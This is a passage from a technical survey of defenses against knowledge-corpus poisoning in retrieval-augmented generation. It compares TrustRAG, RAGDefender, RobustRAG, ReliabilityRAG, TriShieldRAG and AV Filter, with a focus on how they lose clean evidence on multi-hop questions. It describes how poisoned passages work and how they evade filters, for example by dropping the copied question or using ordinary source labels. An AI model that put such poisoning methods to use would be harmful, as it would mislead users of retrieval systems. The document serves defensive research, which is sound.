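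| Radio series | 0.70 | 0.60 | – | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.45 |
| Shirley Temple | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | – | 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.35 |
| Village accountant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The overall mean is 0.38, and the median of the medians is 0.45. Only the film and the sequel exceed both, so the routine estimates two poisoned passages. Two passages make one pair, so the routine selects the single most similar pair, the film and the sequel, and deletes both. With the median from the slides (0.35), it would also count the radio series and delete all three.

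The film's passage is the bridge passage, and the sequel's is the only other one that links Corliss Archer to Shirley Temple. With both removed, Temple's own passage remains and includes her government posts, but nothing in the set connects her to the question.

The deleted passages resemble one another because they are about the same character, and the retriever returned them because the question names her. This kind of filter might therefore tend to remove bridge passages, whereas the filters that compare passages with the question tended to remove answer passages. When several passages are about the linking entity, it could remove answer passages too.

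TrustRAG would probably keep this set, because the three passages on Corliss Archer have an average similarity of 0.70, which is below 0.88. It could make the same mistake only if the clean passages were closer to copies, such as two versions of one article.

### What the two papers measured

Zhou and colleagues report TrustRAG's accuracy on clean data with the first stage alone and with the full system. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

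| Generator and dataset | No retrieval | Retrieval, no filter | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, HotpotQA | 57 | 78 | 74 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 38 | 71 | 70 | 74 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 64 | 82 | 76 | 84 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, Natural Questions | 70 | 69 | 66 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 70 | 71 | 65 | 82 |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 76 | 76 | 76 | 84 |

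The first stage lowered scores by one to six points on HotpotQA and by zero to six on Natural Questions. Each dataset had 100 target questions, so these differences are only a few answers, too few to show whether the stage does more harm on multi-hop questions.

With both stages running, the losses disappear, and some scores rise above those with no filter. But the second stage adds no passages from the corpus, so Llama's rise from 71 to 82 on Natural Questions must come from its memory or from how the second stage has it sort the evidence. The full system's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show how many clean passages the first stage deleted.

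A more direct measure would be a clean retention rate, the share of clean passages that a filter keeps. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, TrustRAG reports this rate and an F1 score for its filtering, but no false-positive rate at the threshold it uses. A retention rate covering all clean passages could be high even if the filter removed many supporting passages.

Despite this loss, the first stage gave only partial protection against a single poisoned passage. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 46% to 54% with the first stage alone, compared with 48% to 81% with no defense. Zhou and colleagues rely on the second stage to stop such attacks, and it lowered the rate to 6% to 18%.

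Kim and colleagues make a stronger claim about RAGDefender. In an appendix, they say that they observed a 3% false-negative rate (the miss rate) "with no false positives". The sentence sits next to an example from MS MARCO and does not say which dataset it covers. Elsewhere they give three clean-side results, all for Natural Questions:

- With as many poisoned passages as clean ones, RAGDefender grouped clean passages with the attack in 0.54% of cases.
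- With no attack, it identified the supporting passage correctly 97% of the time.
- With no attack, accuracy fell by 2% for Google's Gemini and did not measurably change for the other generators.

The 97% figure conflicts with a general claim of no false positives. It also covers only the supporting passage, not the four other clean passages that came with each question in this test.

Another result from the same paper implies a much higher false-positive rate. In a test with 20 poisoned passages and 5 clean ones per question, RAGDefender estimated that 21.4 passages were poisoned, on average. It deletes as many passages as it estimates to be poisoned, so it must have deleted an average of at least 1.4 of the 5 clean ones, a false-positive rate of at least 28%. Kim and colleagues also report that it detected 94% of the poisoned passages in this test. If that means it deleted 18.8 of the 20,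 then 2.6 of the deleted passages were clean, and the false-positive rate was 52%.

For HotpotQA, they don't report how many clean passages were deleted. Accuracy under attack was high, 87% to 90% with GPT-4o as the generator. But they describe the HotpotQA sets as two supporting passages plus the poisoned ones, and mention irrelevant clean passages only for the other two datasets. Without distractors about the bridge entity, the mistake in the Corliss Archer example can't occur.

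If the claim of no false positives covers such HotpotQA sets without an attack, it was certain to hold there, because each set has only two passages. Each passage has the same similarity to the other, so this value is also the overall mean and median. Neither passage exceeds the average, so the estimate is zero and RAGDefender deletes nothing.

### The released programs on Natural Questions

Kumar and Sahaym ran the two released programs with default settings on PoisonedRAG's passages for 100 target questions from Natural Questions, and counted the clean passages each program removed. They tested each question with five clean and five poisoned passages, and with only the five of these ten that the retriever ranked highest. They repeated both tests after deleting the copied question from the start of each poisoned passage.

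| Program and candidates | Clean removed | Clean removed, copied question deleted | Poisoned removed | Poisoned removed, copied question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, ten | 12.2% | 12.2% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| TrustRAG, top five | 9.5% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| RAGDefender, ten | 5.2% | 7.0% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| RAGDefender, top five | 23.8% | 24.6% | 71.4% | 59.6% |

The figures for ten candidates come from 500 clean passages, with 95% intervals of 7.8% to 17.2% for TrustRAG and 2.0% to 9.0% for RAGDefender. TrustRAG removed more of the poison and more of the clean passages, as stricter filters usually do.

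The first column's top-five figures are much less certain. With the copied question, poisoned passages took an average of 4.79 of the top five places. That left only about 21 clean passages across all 100 questions, so 9.5% is two deleted passages and 23.8% is five. Without the copied question, about 260 clean passages reached the top five, and RAGDefender still removed 24.6% of them. That is close to the 28% minimum implied by Kim and colleagues' estimate, although the mix of passages was different.

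TrustRAG returned an empty context on 84 of the 100 questions in the top-five condition with the copied question. On 86 questions, all five passages were poisoned, so deleting everything was usually right. These cases do not raise the false-positive rate, because there was no clean passage to remove. With an empty context, the generator has to answer from memory, and how much accuracy it loses depends on the question. In Zhou and colleagues' results, Llama without retrieval scored 70 on Natural Questions, one point below its score with clean retrieval, and 38 on HotpotQA, 33 points below.

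RAGDefender's single-hop formula always keeps at least one passage. When all five are poisoned, the generator therefore receives at least one poisoned passage and no clean evidence to set against it. This is probably the main reason an average of 1.37 poisoned passages per question survived RAGDefender in this condition, compared with 0.05 for TrustRAG.

These results look worse than those in the original papers mostly because Kumar and Sahaym used a different measure. A system can often still answer a single-hop question after a filter removes several clean passages, so accuracy and the survival of one supporting passage understate how much the filter deletes. The number of candidate passages also matters, since RAGDefender's rate rose more than fourfold from the ten-passage condition to the top-five condition.

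Another difference in the set-up might have hurt RAGDefender. Kumar and Sahaym used the small encoder from its released code, whereas the RAGDefender paper reports a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the ten-candidate condition, the variants of encoder and settings they tried changed no rate by more than 2.8 percentage points, but they did not test the larger encoder, which could separate clean passages from poisoned ones better.

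Zhou and colleagues write that their TrustRAG experiments leave the question out of the poisoned passages, but Kumar and Sahaym found that the released attack code includes it. With ten candidates, TrustRAG removed 12.2% of the clean passages either way. With five, whether any clean passages reach the filter depends on whether the poisoned passages contain the question.

This comparison includes no count of the supporting passages that either program removes on multi-hop questions with distractors. If the removal rates from Natural Questions carried over and errors were independent, TrustRAG would keep both passages of a two-hop chain 77% of the time with ten candidates, and RAGDefender would keep both 90% of the time. At RAGDefender's top-five removal rate of 24.6%, that figure would fall to 57%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because both programs delete passages that resemble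 one another. The bridge passage and the answer passage are often about different things, so the programs might rarely remove both. The losses would then be spread over more chains, and somewhat fewer chains would survive intact.

### Whether a second filter saves useful passages

One possible remedy is to delete a passage only if a second, different filter also flags it. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system in *SeCon-RAG* because they thought existing defenses filtered too aggressively and lost useful information.

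SeCon-RAG's first filter uses k-means and flags passages that lie very close to the centre of their cluster. In the second filter, a language model lists each passage's entities, the relations between them, and the passage's purpose. The model then compares this with the same information from ten passages per dataset that Si and colleagues had checked by hand. It scores the resemblance from 0 to 1, and the filter flags passages with low scores. Si and colleagues expected true passages to have densely connected entities and poisoned ones to contain isolated claims.

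Requiring both flags should reduce false positives. If the filters flagged 10% and 20% of clean passages and erred independently, only 2% of clean passages would get both flags. The reduction would be smaller if the same clean passages tended to trigger both filters. Requiring both flags also raises the miss rate, since a poisoned passage stays in if either filter fails to flag it.

The printed formulas do not quite match this description. Taken literally, they delete passages far from the centre of a cluster, whereas the text describes tightly clustered passages as suspicious. This is probably a notation error, but anyone rebuilding the filter from the paper would have to decide which version to implement.

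A later stage could still remove some of the clean passages that the earlier stage keeps. After retrieval, a language model checks whether each passage fits the question, the other passages and the model's internal knowledge, and SeCon-RAG discards any passage the model labels poisoned, conflicting or irrelevant. No second filter confirms these decisions. The model could easily classify a passage containing the answer as irrelevant if the passage doesn't mention anyone named in the question.

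Si and colleagues evaluate SeCon-RAG by accuracy and attack success rate. They do not measure how many useful passages it keeps, and Kumar and Sahaym, in their survey, found no false-positive rate in the paper. On clean HotpotQA data, SeCon-RAG was 5 to 14 points more accurate than an undefended system with each of the five generators. It was also more accurate than TrustRAG with four of the five.

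The whole system works well on clean questions, but those results don't establish that it keeps more of the evidence. A filter can raise accuracy by deleting distractors even while it deletes some supporting passages, and the final stage also draws on the generator's memory. To test the claim about useful information, Si and colleagues would need to count the supporting passages that remain after the cluster filter alone, after the combined filter and after the final stage.

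## Treating disagreement as a sign of attack: RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and TriShieldRAG

A filter that looks for near-copies has little to detect when the attacker plants a single poisoned passage. That passage should still stand out because it supports an answer that the clean passages don't. RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and TriShieldRAG all use disagreement between answers to limit a poisoned passage's influence. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG get these answers by showing the model one or a few passages at a time. On a multi-hop question, a clean passage read alone may lead to no answer, or to a different answer than another clean passage does, so these defenses can treat good evidence as noise or as an attack.

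### How RobustRAG combines separate answers

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG splits the $k$ retrieved passages into groups of $\omega$ neighbours in the ranking. With $\omega = 1$, every passage is its own group. The generator answers the question separately for each group, using only that group's passages, and RobustRAG combines the answers. A poisoned passage is in only one group, so it can corrupt only one answer.

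Combining free text is harder than counting votes, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods:

- **Keyword aggregation** extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The generator then writes the final answer from the keywords with high counts, without seeing any passages.
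- **Decoding aggregation** builds the final answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The generator estimates the probability of each possible next token separately for every group, and RobustRAG combines the estimates. No probability can exceed 1, so in an average over ten groups, one poisoned group can shift a token's value by at most 0.1.

These limits also apply to clean passages, because the keyword count doesn't depend on who wrote a passage. Any threshold that excludes a keyword found in only one poisoned passage also excludes a fact found in only one clean passage. That fact never reaches the final step, so it is lost even though RobustRAG doesn't delete passages as the earlier filters do.

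### What RobustRAG guarantees

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the quality of an answer under attack. Let $a$ be the reference answer to a question, $r'$ the system's answer under attack, and $M(r', a)$ its score. The defense is $\tau$-robust on that question if

$$M(r', a) \ge \tau$$

for every answer $r'$ that an attacker could cause by injecting up to $k'$ passages. The attacker may write anything in those passages, place them anywhere in the ranking, and know everything about the defense. In question answering, $M$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $\tau = 1$ means that no attack of this size can make the answer wrong.

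Unlike an attack success rate, this bound doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried. But computing it requires the reference answer, so it describes performance on a test set and gives no guarantee for a user's new question.

Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG had 71% accuracy without an attack on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, compared with 69% for an undefended system. They could certify 38% of the answers, so RobustRAG answered about a third of the questions correctly with no guarantee that the answer would stay correct under attack. Their tests mainly use one malicious passage among ten.

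The guarantee is possible only when useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a human couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. This condition works well when each useful passage contains the answer, but it is not sufficient for multi-hop questions.

Suppose that a question needs several facts and each appears in one passage. The groups don't overlap, so at most one of them can contain the whole chain. If $n_c$ is the number of groups that do, then

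$$n_c \le 1$$

The correct answer therefore gets at most one fully supported vote. A single poisoned passage can produce a vote against it, so the two supporting passages in a two-hop question can't outvote the poisoned one.

With one passage per group ($\omega = 1$), no group holds the whole chain, even without an attack. Larger groups help somewhat. If the ranking were random and the groups equal in size, two given passages out of $k$ would share a group with probability $(\omega - 1)/(k - 1)$. For ten passages, that is 11% with groups of two and 44% with groups of five. The real odds may be better, because both supporting passages often rank above most distractors. But groups of five produce only two answers, and one poisoned passage can corrupt one of them.

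### How ReliabilityRAG chooses passages

Three of RobustRAG's authors also worked on ReliabilityRAG. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argued that RobustRAG loses too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or token probabilities. ReliabilityRAG also collects separate answers but uses them only to choose passages, which the generator then reads together:

1. The generator answers the question from each passage alone. The prompt tells it to write "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information, and ReliabilityRAG removes every passage that gets this response.
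2. An entailment model compares each pair of remaining answers. If it gives a probability above 0.5 that they contradict each other, ReliabilityRAG draws an edge between the two passages.
3. ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest set of passages with no edges between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
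4. The generator answers the question from the passages in this set.

Ten passages have only 1,024 subsets, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. Shen and colleagues illustrate the tie-break with five passages, two of them poisoned. Passages 1, 2 and 3 form one consistent set, and passages 1, 2 and 5 form another. ReliabilityRAG keeps the first set because passage 3 ranks higher than passage 5. The researchers favour higher ranks because search engine developers have spent decades fighting manipulation, so an attacker should find it harder to reach first place than tenth.

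The "I don't know" filter was a late addition. The theory assumes that all clean passages are relevant, but the search results in the experiments were noisy, and Shen and colleagues call the filter "merely a convenience" for handling that noise. Yet it is the step most likely to delete supporting passages on multi-hop questions, and no later step restores them.

Single-hop questions have some protection against a mistaken "I don't know" because the answer tends to appear in more than one passage. On average, 31% of the passages for Natural Questions contained the correct answer word for word, as did 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA, which is about two or three passages in every ten. Multi-hop questions rarely have this redundancy.

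### What ReliabilityRAG guarantees

ReliabilityRAG's main theorem allows the entailment model to make two kinds of error. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the probability that it reports a contradiction between the answers from two clean passages, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it misses one between a clean and a poisoned passage. Let $c$ be the number of clean passages. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned, and that

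$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{c}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)c - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,c}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant below 1/2, $\delta$ is a constant below 1, and $e \approx 2.718$. If the errors are also independent, then for large enough $k$ the chosen set contains no poisoned passage with probability at least $1 - e^{-O(k)}$. The chance of failure therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

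With eight clean passages, two poisoned ones and $\mu = 1/4$, the limits are about 3% for $\epsilon_1$ and just under 23% for $\epsilon_2$. These limits are demanding, but Shen and colleagues also simulated sets of ten and twenty passages with an $\epsilon_1$ of 5% and an $\epsilon_2$ of 20% or 40%. In sets of ten, poisoned passages rarely got through unless there were more than about three.

The theorem guarantees that the chosen set contains no poison, but not that it contains the evidence. A set containing only one irrelevant clean passage would satisfy it, even if the defense had deleted every supporting passage.

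A second theorem does guarantee that ReliabilityRAG keeps every clean passage and no poisoned ones, provided the entailment model is perfect and fewer than half of the passages are poisoned. But the theorem also assumes that clean passages never lead to contradictory answers. On a multi-hop question, the generator may give contradictory answers when it reads two clean passages separately. A perfect entailment model would correctly detect the contradiction, and ReliabilityRAG would delete a clean passage.

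Multi-hop questions also tend to fall outside the main theorem because its $k$ counts only relevant passages, and at most one-fifth of these can be poisoned. A two-hop question with two supporting passages and one poisoned passage has $k = 3$, so a third of the passages are poisoned.

### The Shirley Temple question, one passage at a time

Answering the Shirley Temple question requires both supporting passages, because one links her to the film and the other lists her government posts. The following analysis is inferred from how the two methods work, not taken from a reported experiment. It assumes ten clean passages and no attack.

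Suppose RobustRAG uses keyword aggregation with one passage per group. Given only the film's passage, the generator might reply that Shirley Temple played the part but that the passage gives no government position. It might also name her when given the sequel's passage. Given only Temple's passage, it might decline to answer, or guess that the question is about her and reply "Chief of Protocol". "Shirley Temple" could then appear in two or three answers, but "Chief of Protocol" in only one. With a threshold of two, the final prompt would include her name but not her post, and the generator would have to supply the post from its training.

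Keyword aggregation could connect the two facts if several passages led the generator to mention "Chief of Protocol". That keyword would then also pass the threshold, and the final prompt would include everything needed to answer the question.

ReliabilityRAG's result depends on what the generator considers relevant information:

| Answer from the film's passage | Answer from Temple's passage | Supporting passages that remain |
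|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Neither |
| "Shirley Temple" | "I don't know" | Film only |
| "I don't know" | "Chief of Protocol" | Temple only |
| "Shirley Temple" | "Chief of Protocol", judged contradictory | Probably film only |
| "Shirley Temple" | "Chief of Protocol", not judged contradictory | Both, unless other passages contradict them |

Only the last row keeps the full chain. In the fourth row, the passage on the sequel probably also leads to "Shirley Temple", so the passages on the film and the sequel form a larger consistent set than Temple's passage alone. Even without the sequel, the film's passage would probably rank higher than Temple's because it shares names with the question, and the tie-break would then favour it. Preferring higher-ranked passages therefore puts answer passages at a disadvantage, since they already tend to score low on similarity to the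 question.

If the generator writes "I don't know" for all ten passages, none remain, and the system must answer from memory even though the original passages had all the evidence.

Reading passages separately can also harm comparison questions, which similarity scores handled well. One passage gives Scott Derrickson's nationality and another gives Ed Wood's, but neither alone shows whether the two match. The generator might write "I don't know" for both. If it writes "American" for both, the answers agree and ReliabilityRAG can keep the two passages. But for two people of different nationalities, it might write "American" and "British". An entailment model could treat those answers as contradictory, and ReliabilityRAG would then delete one of the passages. It would therefore lose evidence mainly on questions whose correct answer is no.

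The loss of correct answers may be smaller than the loss of evidence. A generator that learned in training who played Corliss Archer could answer from Temple's passage alone. Training is less likely to help with a company's internal documents, which the training data probably didn't include.

### Accuracy on single-hop questions

Shen and colleagues compared the two defenses on 500 questions from Natural Questions, using ten Google search results per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without an attack and with one poisoned passage, ranked first or tenth. RobustRAG used keyword aggregation.

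| Generator and defense | No attack | Poison ranked first | Poison ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 56.2 | 56.4 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 58.4 | 47.8 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RobustRAG | 51.4 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
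| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

RobustRAG's accuracy changed little under attack, but the defense lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points when there was no attack. ReliabilityRAG barely lowered accuracy and sometimes improved it, probably because it removed distractors. Letting the generator read the chosen passages together seems to avoid much of RobustRAG's loss, at least when one passage can answer the question.

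In another task from the same paper, the generator wrote a short biography, which a language model graded from 0 to 100. Without an attack, RobustRAG scored 14 to 20 points below the undefended system, while ReliabilityRAG stayed within a point of it. A biography draws on facts from several passages, many of which may appear only once, so this result fits the expectation that RobustRAG loses facts that aren't repeated. ReliabilityRAG's score doesn't show that it can preserve a chain, because each passage in this task can be relevant to the named person on its own, whereas Temple's passage seems relevant only to a reader who knows about her role.

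One robustness test shows that accuracy can hide the loss of clean passages when several of them repeat the answer. Shen and colleagues reversed each of the entailment model's verdicts with probability 0.5, which made the verdicts random. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA and a planted passage containing instructions to the model, accuracy fell from 68% to 55% when this passage ranked first and from 60% to 51% when it ranked tenth. If ten passages entered a graph with random edges, the largest set without contradictions would typically have four members. ReliabilityRAG could thus have been deleting more than half of the passages at random, yet it lost only 9 to 13 points. Such a cut would be much less likely to spare both passages of a two-hop chain than one of several passages that repeat an answer.

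Shen and colleagues introduced even more repetition in their tests with several attacked passages by replacing each passage that lacked the answer with a rephrased copy of one that contained it. This separates the effect of the attack from that of noisy search results, but it also gives every clean passage the whole answer. With four of ten passages attacked, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. We can infer little from these figures about multi-hop questions, where the supporting passages contain different facts.

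### RobustRAG against a poisoned majority

RobustRAG did much worse in the paper that introduced RAGDefender. Kim and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator and three methods of writing poisoned passages. Its accuracy was 18% with PoisonedRAG, 11% with an attack that introduces typing errors, and 18% with misinformation written by a language model. The attack success rates were 84%, 55% and 54%, respectively. RAGDefender's accuracy was 73% to 75%.

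But each question in this test had 20 poisoned passages and 5 clean ones, and only one of the clean ones was a supporting passage. RobustRAG's guarantee requires useful clean passages to outnumber malicious ones, so its failure here was expected. The result shows that RobustRAG gives little protection against a poisoned majority, which an attacker might well achieve. It doesn't show how much clean evidence RobustRAG loses, or how well it works when one passage in ten is poisoned.

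Kim and colleagues also ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, and found that RAGDefender did better at every ratio of poisoned to clean passages. But their set-up paired two supporting passages with at least two poisoned ones, so even the lowest ratio was outside RobustRAG's stated conditions. Its poor results could come from the number of poisoned passages, from reading linked facts separately, or from both.

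Running RobustRAG on clean HotpotQA passage sets, with the usual distractors, would separate these causes. If the generator could answer a question from all the passages together but RobustRAG could not, the loss would have to come from isolating the passages or combining the separate answers.

### Reading passages in pairs

ReliabilityRAG has a second version for sets of up to hundreds of passages, which might seem better suited to linked facts. It draws small random samples of passages, gets an answer from each sample, and then looks for the largest set of answers that don't contradict each other. Shen and colleagues drew 20 samples of two passages each from a set of 50. The chance of drawing a passage fell by 10% with each step down the ranking.

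A pair can contain both supporting passages of a two-hop question, but rarely will. With those settings, a given pair has about a 1.8% chance of containing the passages ranked first and second, and there is about a 31% chance that at least one of the 20 pairs contains both. If the supporting passages rank first and fifth, the chance for the 20 pairs falls to 23%. In most runs, then, the generator would write the separate answers without ever receiving the two facts together.

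Larger samples would help, but each one would be more likely to include poison. If poisoned passages have a total weight of $\eta$, a sample of $s$ passages is clean with probability

$$p_{\text{clean}} = (1 - \eta)^s$$

The guarantee for this version needs more than half of the samples to be clean. With $T$ samples, the probability of falling short is at most

$$\exp\left(-2T\left(p_{\text{clean}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

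In Shen and colleagues' example, with 20 pairs and $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is about 2%. With four passages per sample, enough for a four-hop chain, the same formula would give about 38%. With seven, $p_{\text{clean}}$ would drop below one-half and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Their experiments show a similar trade-off. Larger samples generally lowered accuracy when the attacked passage ranked first or 25th, but slightly larger samples could improve it when that passage ranked last and was unlikely to be sampled.

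### TriShieldRAG's vote and second retrieval

TriShieldRAG lets its models read the passages together, so a model can connect the film with Shirley Temple. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built it from three layers:

1. The first layer blocks passages with suspicious wording, such as an exact copy of the question.
2. The second gives each remaining passage a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
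3. In the third, three language models (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the same passages. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise, it discards the third of the passages with the lowest trust scores, retrieves again and holds another vote. It accepts the outcome of this second vote even if the models still disagree.

The trust score of a passage $d$ is

$$\text{trust}(d) = 0.45\,\text{prov}(d) + 0.35\,c(d) + 0.20\,\text{rel}(d)$$

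Here $\text{prov}(d)$ is a rating of the passage's source, $c(d)$ measures how much of the passage's vocabulary appears in the other retrieved passages, and $\text{rel}(d)$ is the retriever's relevance score.

Against PoisonedRAG's original passages, TriShieldRAG lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA. Almost all of this protection came from recognizing the question that PoisonedRAG copies into each passage. When Mohanty and colleagues left out the copied question and gave each poisoned passage an ordinary title, TriShieldRAG's first layer blocked none of the passages. The attack then succeeded 85% of the time on HotpotQA with the defense and 86% without it. On Natural Questions, it succeeded slightly more often with the defense (62%) than without it (56%).

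### Clean passages lost in the second retrieval

Mohanty and colleagues also measured what the third layer discards. For 100 target questions from Natural Questions, they built sets of five passages, of which zero to five were poisoned, again without the copied question. They counted the questions for which the second retrieval discarded a clean passage.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement | Questions that lost a clean passage |
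|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The third layer thus did the most damage to clean evidence when there was no attack, with a set-level false-positive rate of 11%. A third of five passages is one or two, so the rate per passage was only about 2% to 4%. That might not matter much for a single-hop question.

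Mohanty and colleagues explain the 11 cases by noting that the three models sometimes worded the same fact differently, which the system counted as disagreement. When all five passages were poisoned, the models agreed on the false answer, so there was little disagreement to trigger another retrieval.

Agreement explains the last row of the table better than the others. With three or four poisoned passages, the models agreed less than they did with none, yet no question lost a clean passage. With five, there was no clean passage left to lose. The smaller number of clean passages explains only part of the decline in questions that lost one. If losses had been proportional to the number of clean passages available, about 9 questions would have lost one with one poisoned passage and 7 with two, instead of 6 and 1. These counts are small and come from a single run.

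A simpler explanation is that without an attack, every passage the system discards is clean. During an attack, it can discard poisoned passages instead, and the test made this easier than usual. Mohanty and colleagues labelled the planted passages as poisoned, which lowered their source rating from 0.5 to 0.1 and gave clean passages an advantage of 0.18 in the trust score. They acknowledge that a real attacker could avoid this penalty by using an ordinary source label.

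Without that label, the second retrieval would probably discard more clean passages during an attack. Poisoned passages written to support the same claim share vocabulary, so they raise one another's trust scores once there are enough of them. Mohanty and colleagues write that the second retrieval then discards the clean passage, but their table shows no clean passages lost when there are three or more poisoned ones. The finding that clean sets lose more evidence than attacked ones may therefore depend on the labels.

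They counted discarded clean passages only on Natural Questions, so the rate on multi-hop questions is unknown. Their HotpotQA measurements suggest the trust score works less well there. When four of the five passages were poisoned, the most trusted passage was poisoned for 63% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 32% for Natural Questions. Clean passages also shared slightly less vocabulary with one another on HotpotQA, with an average $c(d)$ of 0.52, compared with 0.56 on Natural Questions.

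Low trust scores could be a particular problem for passages that contain the answer. In the Shirley Temple example, the passages on the film, the sequel and the radio series share names and terms, while Temple's own passage has less in common with them and with the question. If all the sources had the same rating, hers would probably rank near the bottom, along with the passage on the village accountant. The system could then discard the passage with the answer merely because the three models differed in wording. The new retrieval would bring it back only if it used a query other than the original question, or if the system allowed discarded passages to return.

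Mohanty and colleagues consider RobustRAG's approach sounder than their own, because models that read the same passages can all make the same mistake. Using models from three companies didn't prevent this. Reading each passage separately makes the answers more independent, but when the facts are linked, it also removes the context that makes each passage useful.

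## Removing the passages that influence the answer most: AV Filter

A generator that reads all the passages together can connect facts across them, but a single poisoned passage can then determine the answer. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue that such a passage can be detected because it can override the clean passages only by influencing the answer far more than they do. Their Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) estimates each passage's influence and removes the most influential one when the influence is very uneven. On a bridge question, however, the most influential passage may be a clean one that contains the answer.

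### The passage attention score

When a language model writes a token, it calculates an attention weight for every earlier token, which sets how much that token contributes to the computation. Each layer of the model has parallel units, called heads, and each head calculates its own set of weights, which add up to 1.

AV Filter averages the weights over all layers and heads. This gives a single number $A[i,j]$ for the attention from the $i$-th token of the answer to the $j$-th token of the prompt. A passage $z_t$ then gets the score

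$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t, A) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)} A[i,j]$$

where $l$ is the length of the answer and $\mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)$ contains the $\alpha$ tokens of the passage that receive the most attention. Dividing by the total for all $k$ passages gives the normalized passage attention score:

$$\mathrm{NormScore}_\alpha(z_t) = \frac{\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t, A)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_i, A)}$$

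As a percentage, this is the passage's share of the attention. Choudhary and colleagues tried $\alpha = 5$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\alpha = \infty$, where $\alpha = \infty$ counts every token. The smaller values keep long passages from scoring high merely because they have more tokens. They also base the score on the few words that draw most of the attention, which in a poisoned passage are usually the words of the false answer.

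The score is only a rough measure of influence, and Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that attention shows what caused an answer. Computing the score requires access to the model's internal weights. These are not available for GPT-4o, so they used scores from Mistral-7B instead.

### The removal loop

The filter needs two settings: a variance threshold $\delta$ and the largest share of poisoned passages the user expects, $\epsilon$. It works as follows:

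1. It sorts the passages by attention score, to reduce the advantage that text near the end of a prompt tends to have.
2. It runs the model on the current passages and calculates each one's share of the attention.
3. It stops if the variance of these shares is at most $\delta$.
4. Otherwise, it removes the passage with the largest share and returns to step 2, unless only $\lfloor(1-\epsilon)k\rfloor$ passages remain.

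Most of the experiments use ten passages and $\epsilon = 0.1$, which lets the filter remove only one passage. To choose $\delta$, Choudhary and colleagues ran Llama 2 on clean sets from RealtimeQA and took the mean variance plus one standard deviation, which came to 26.2. They used this value for the other models and datasets too.

Suppose that five passages answer the question of who runs OpenAI. Four are clean, one is poisoned, and $\epsilon$ is 0.4, so at least three passages must remain. The model gives the false answer, and the clean passages get 15%, 13%, 12% and 10% of the attention, while the poisoned one gets 50%. The mean is 20%, so the variance is

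$$\frac{(-5)^2 + (-7)^2 + (-8)^2 + (-10)^2 + 30^2}{5} = 227.6$$

This is far above 26.2, so the filter removes the poisoned passage. On the next pass, the model answers correctly, and the shares are 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. Their variance is 5, below 26.2, so the filter stops.

The threshold allows the passages that stand out to get more attention in total when there are more of them. In a set of ten where one passage stands out and the other nine are equal, the variance passes 26.2 once that passage gets about 25% of the attention. If two passages stand out equally, the limit is about 20% each, or 40% together. Five that stand out equally can get about 75% together before the filter acts. The filter therefore allows much more total attention on five passages that repeat an answer than on two passages that an answer depends on.

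### When only one passage contains the answer

Choudhary and colleagues explicitly assume that the clean passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two support it, so that removing one never eliminates the answer. They acknowledge that if very few clean passages contain the answer, those passages may also receive high attention, and the filter may remove them.

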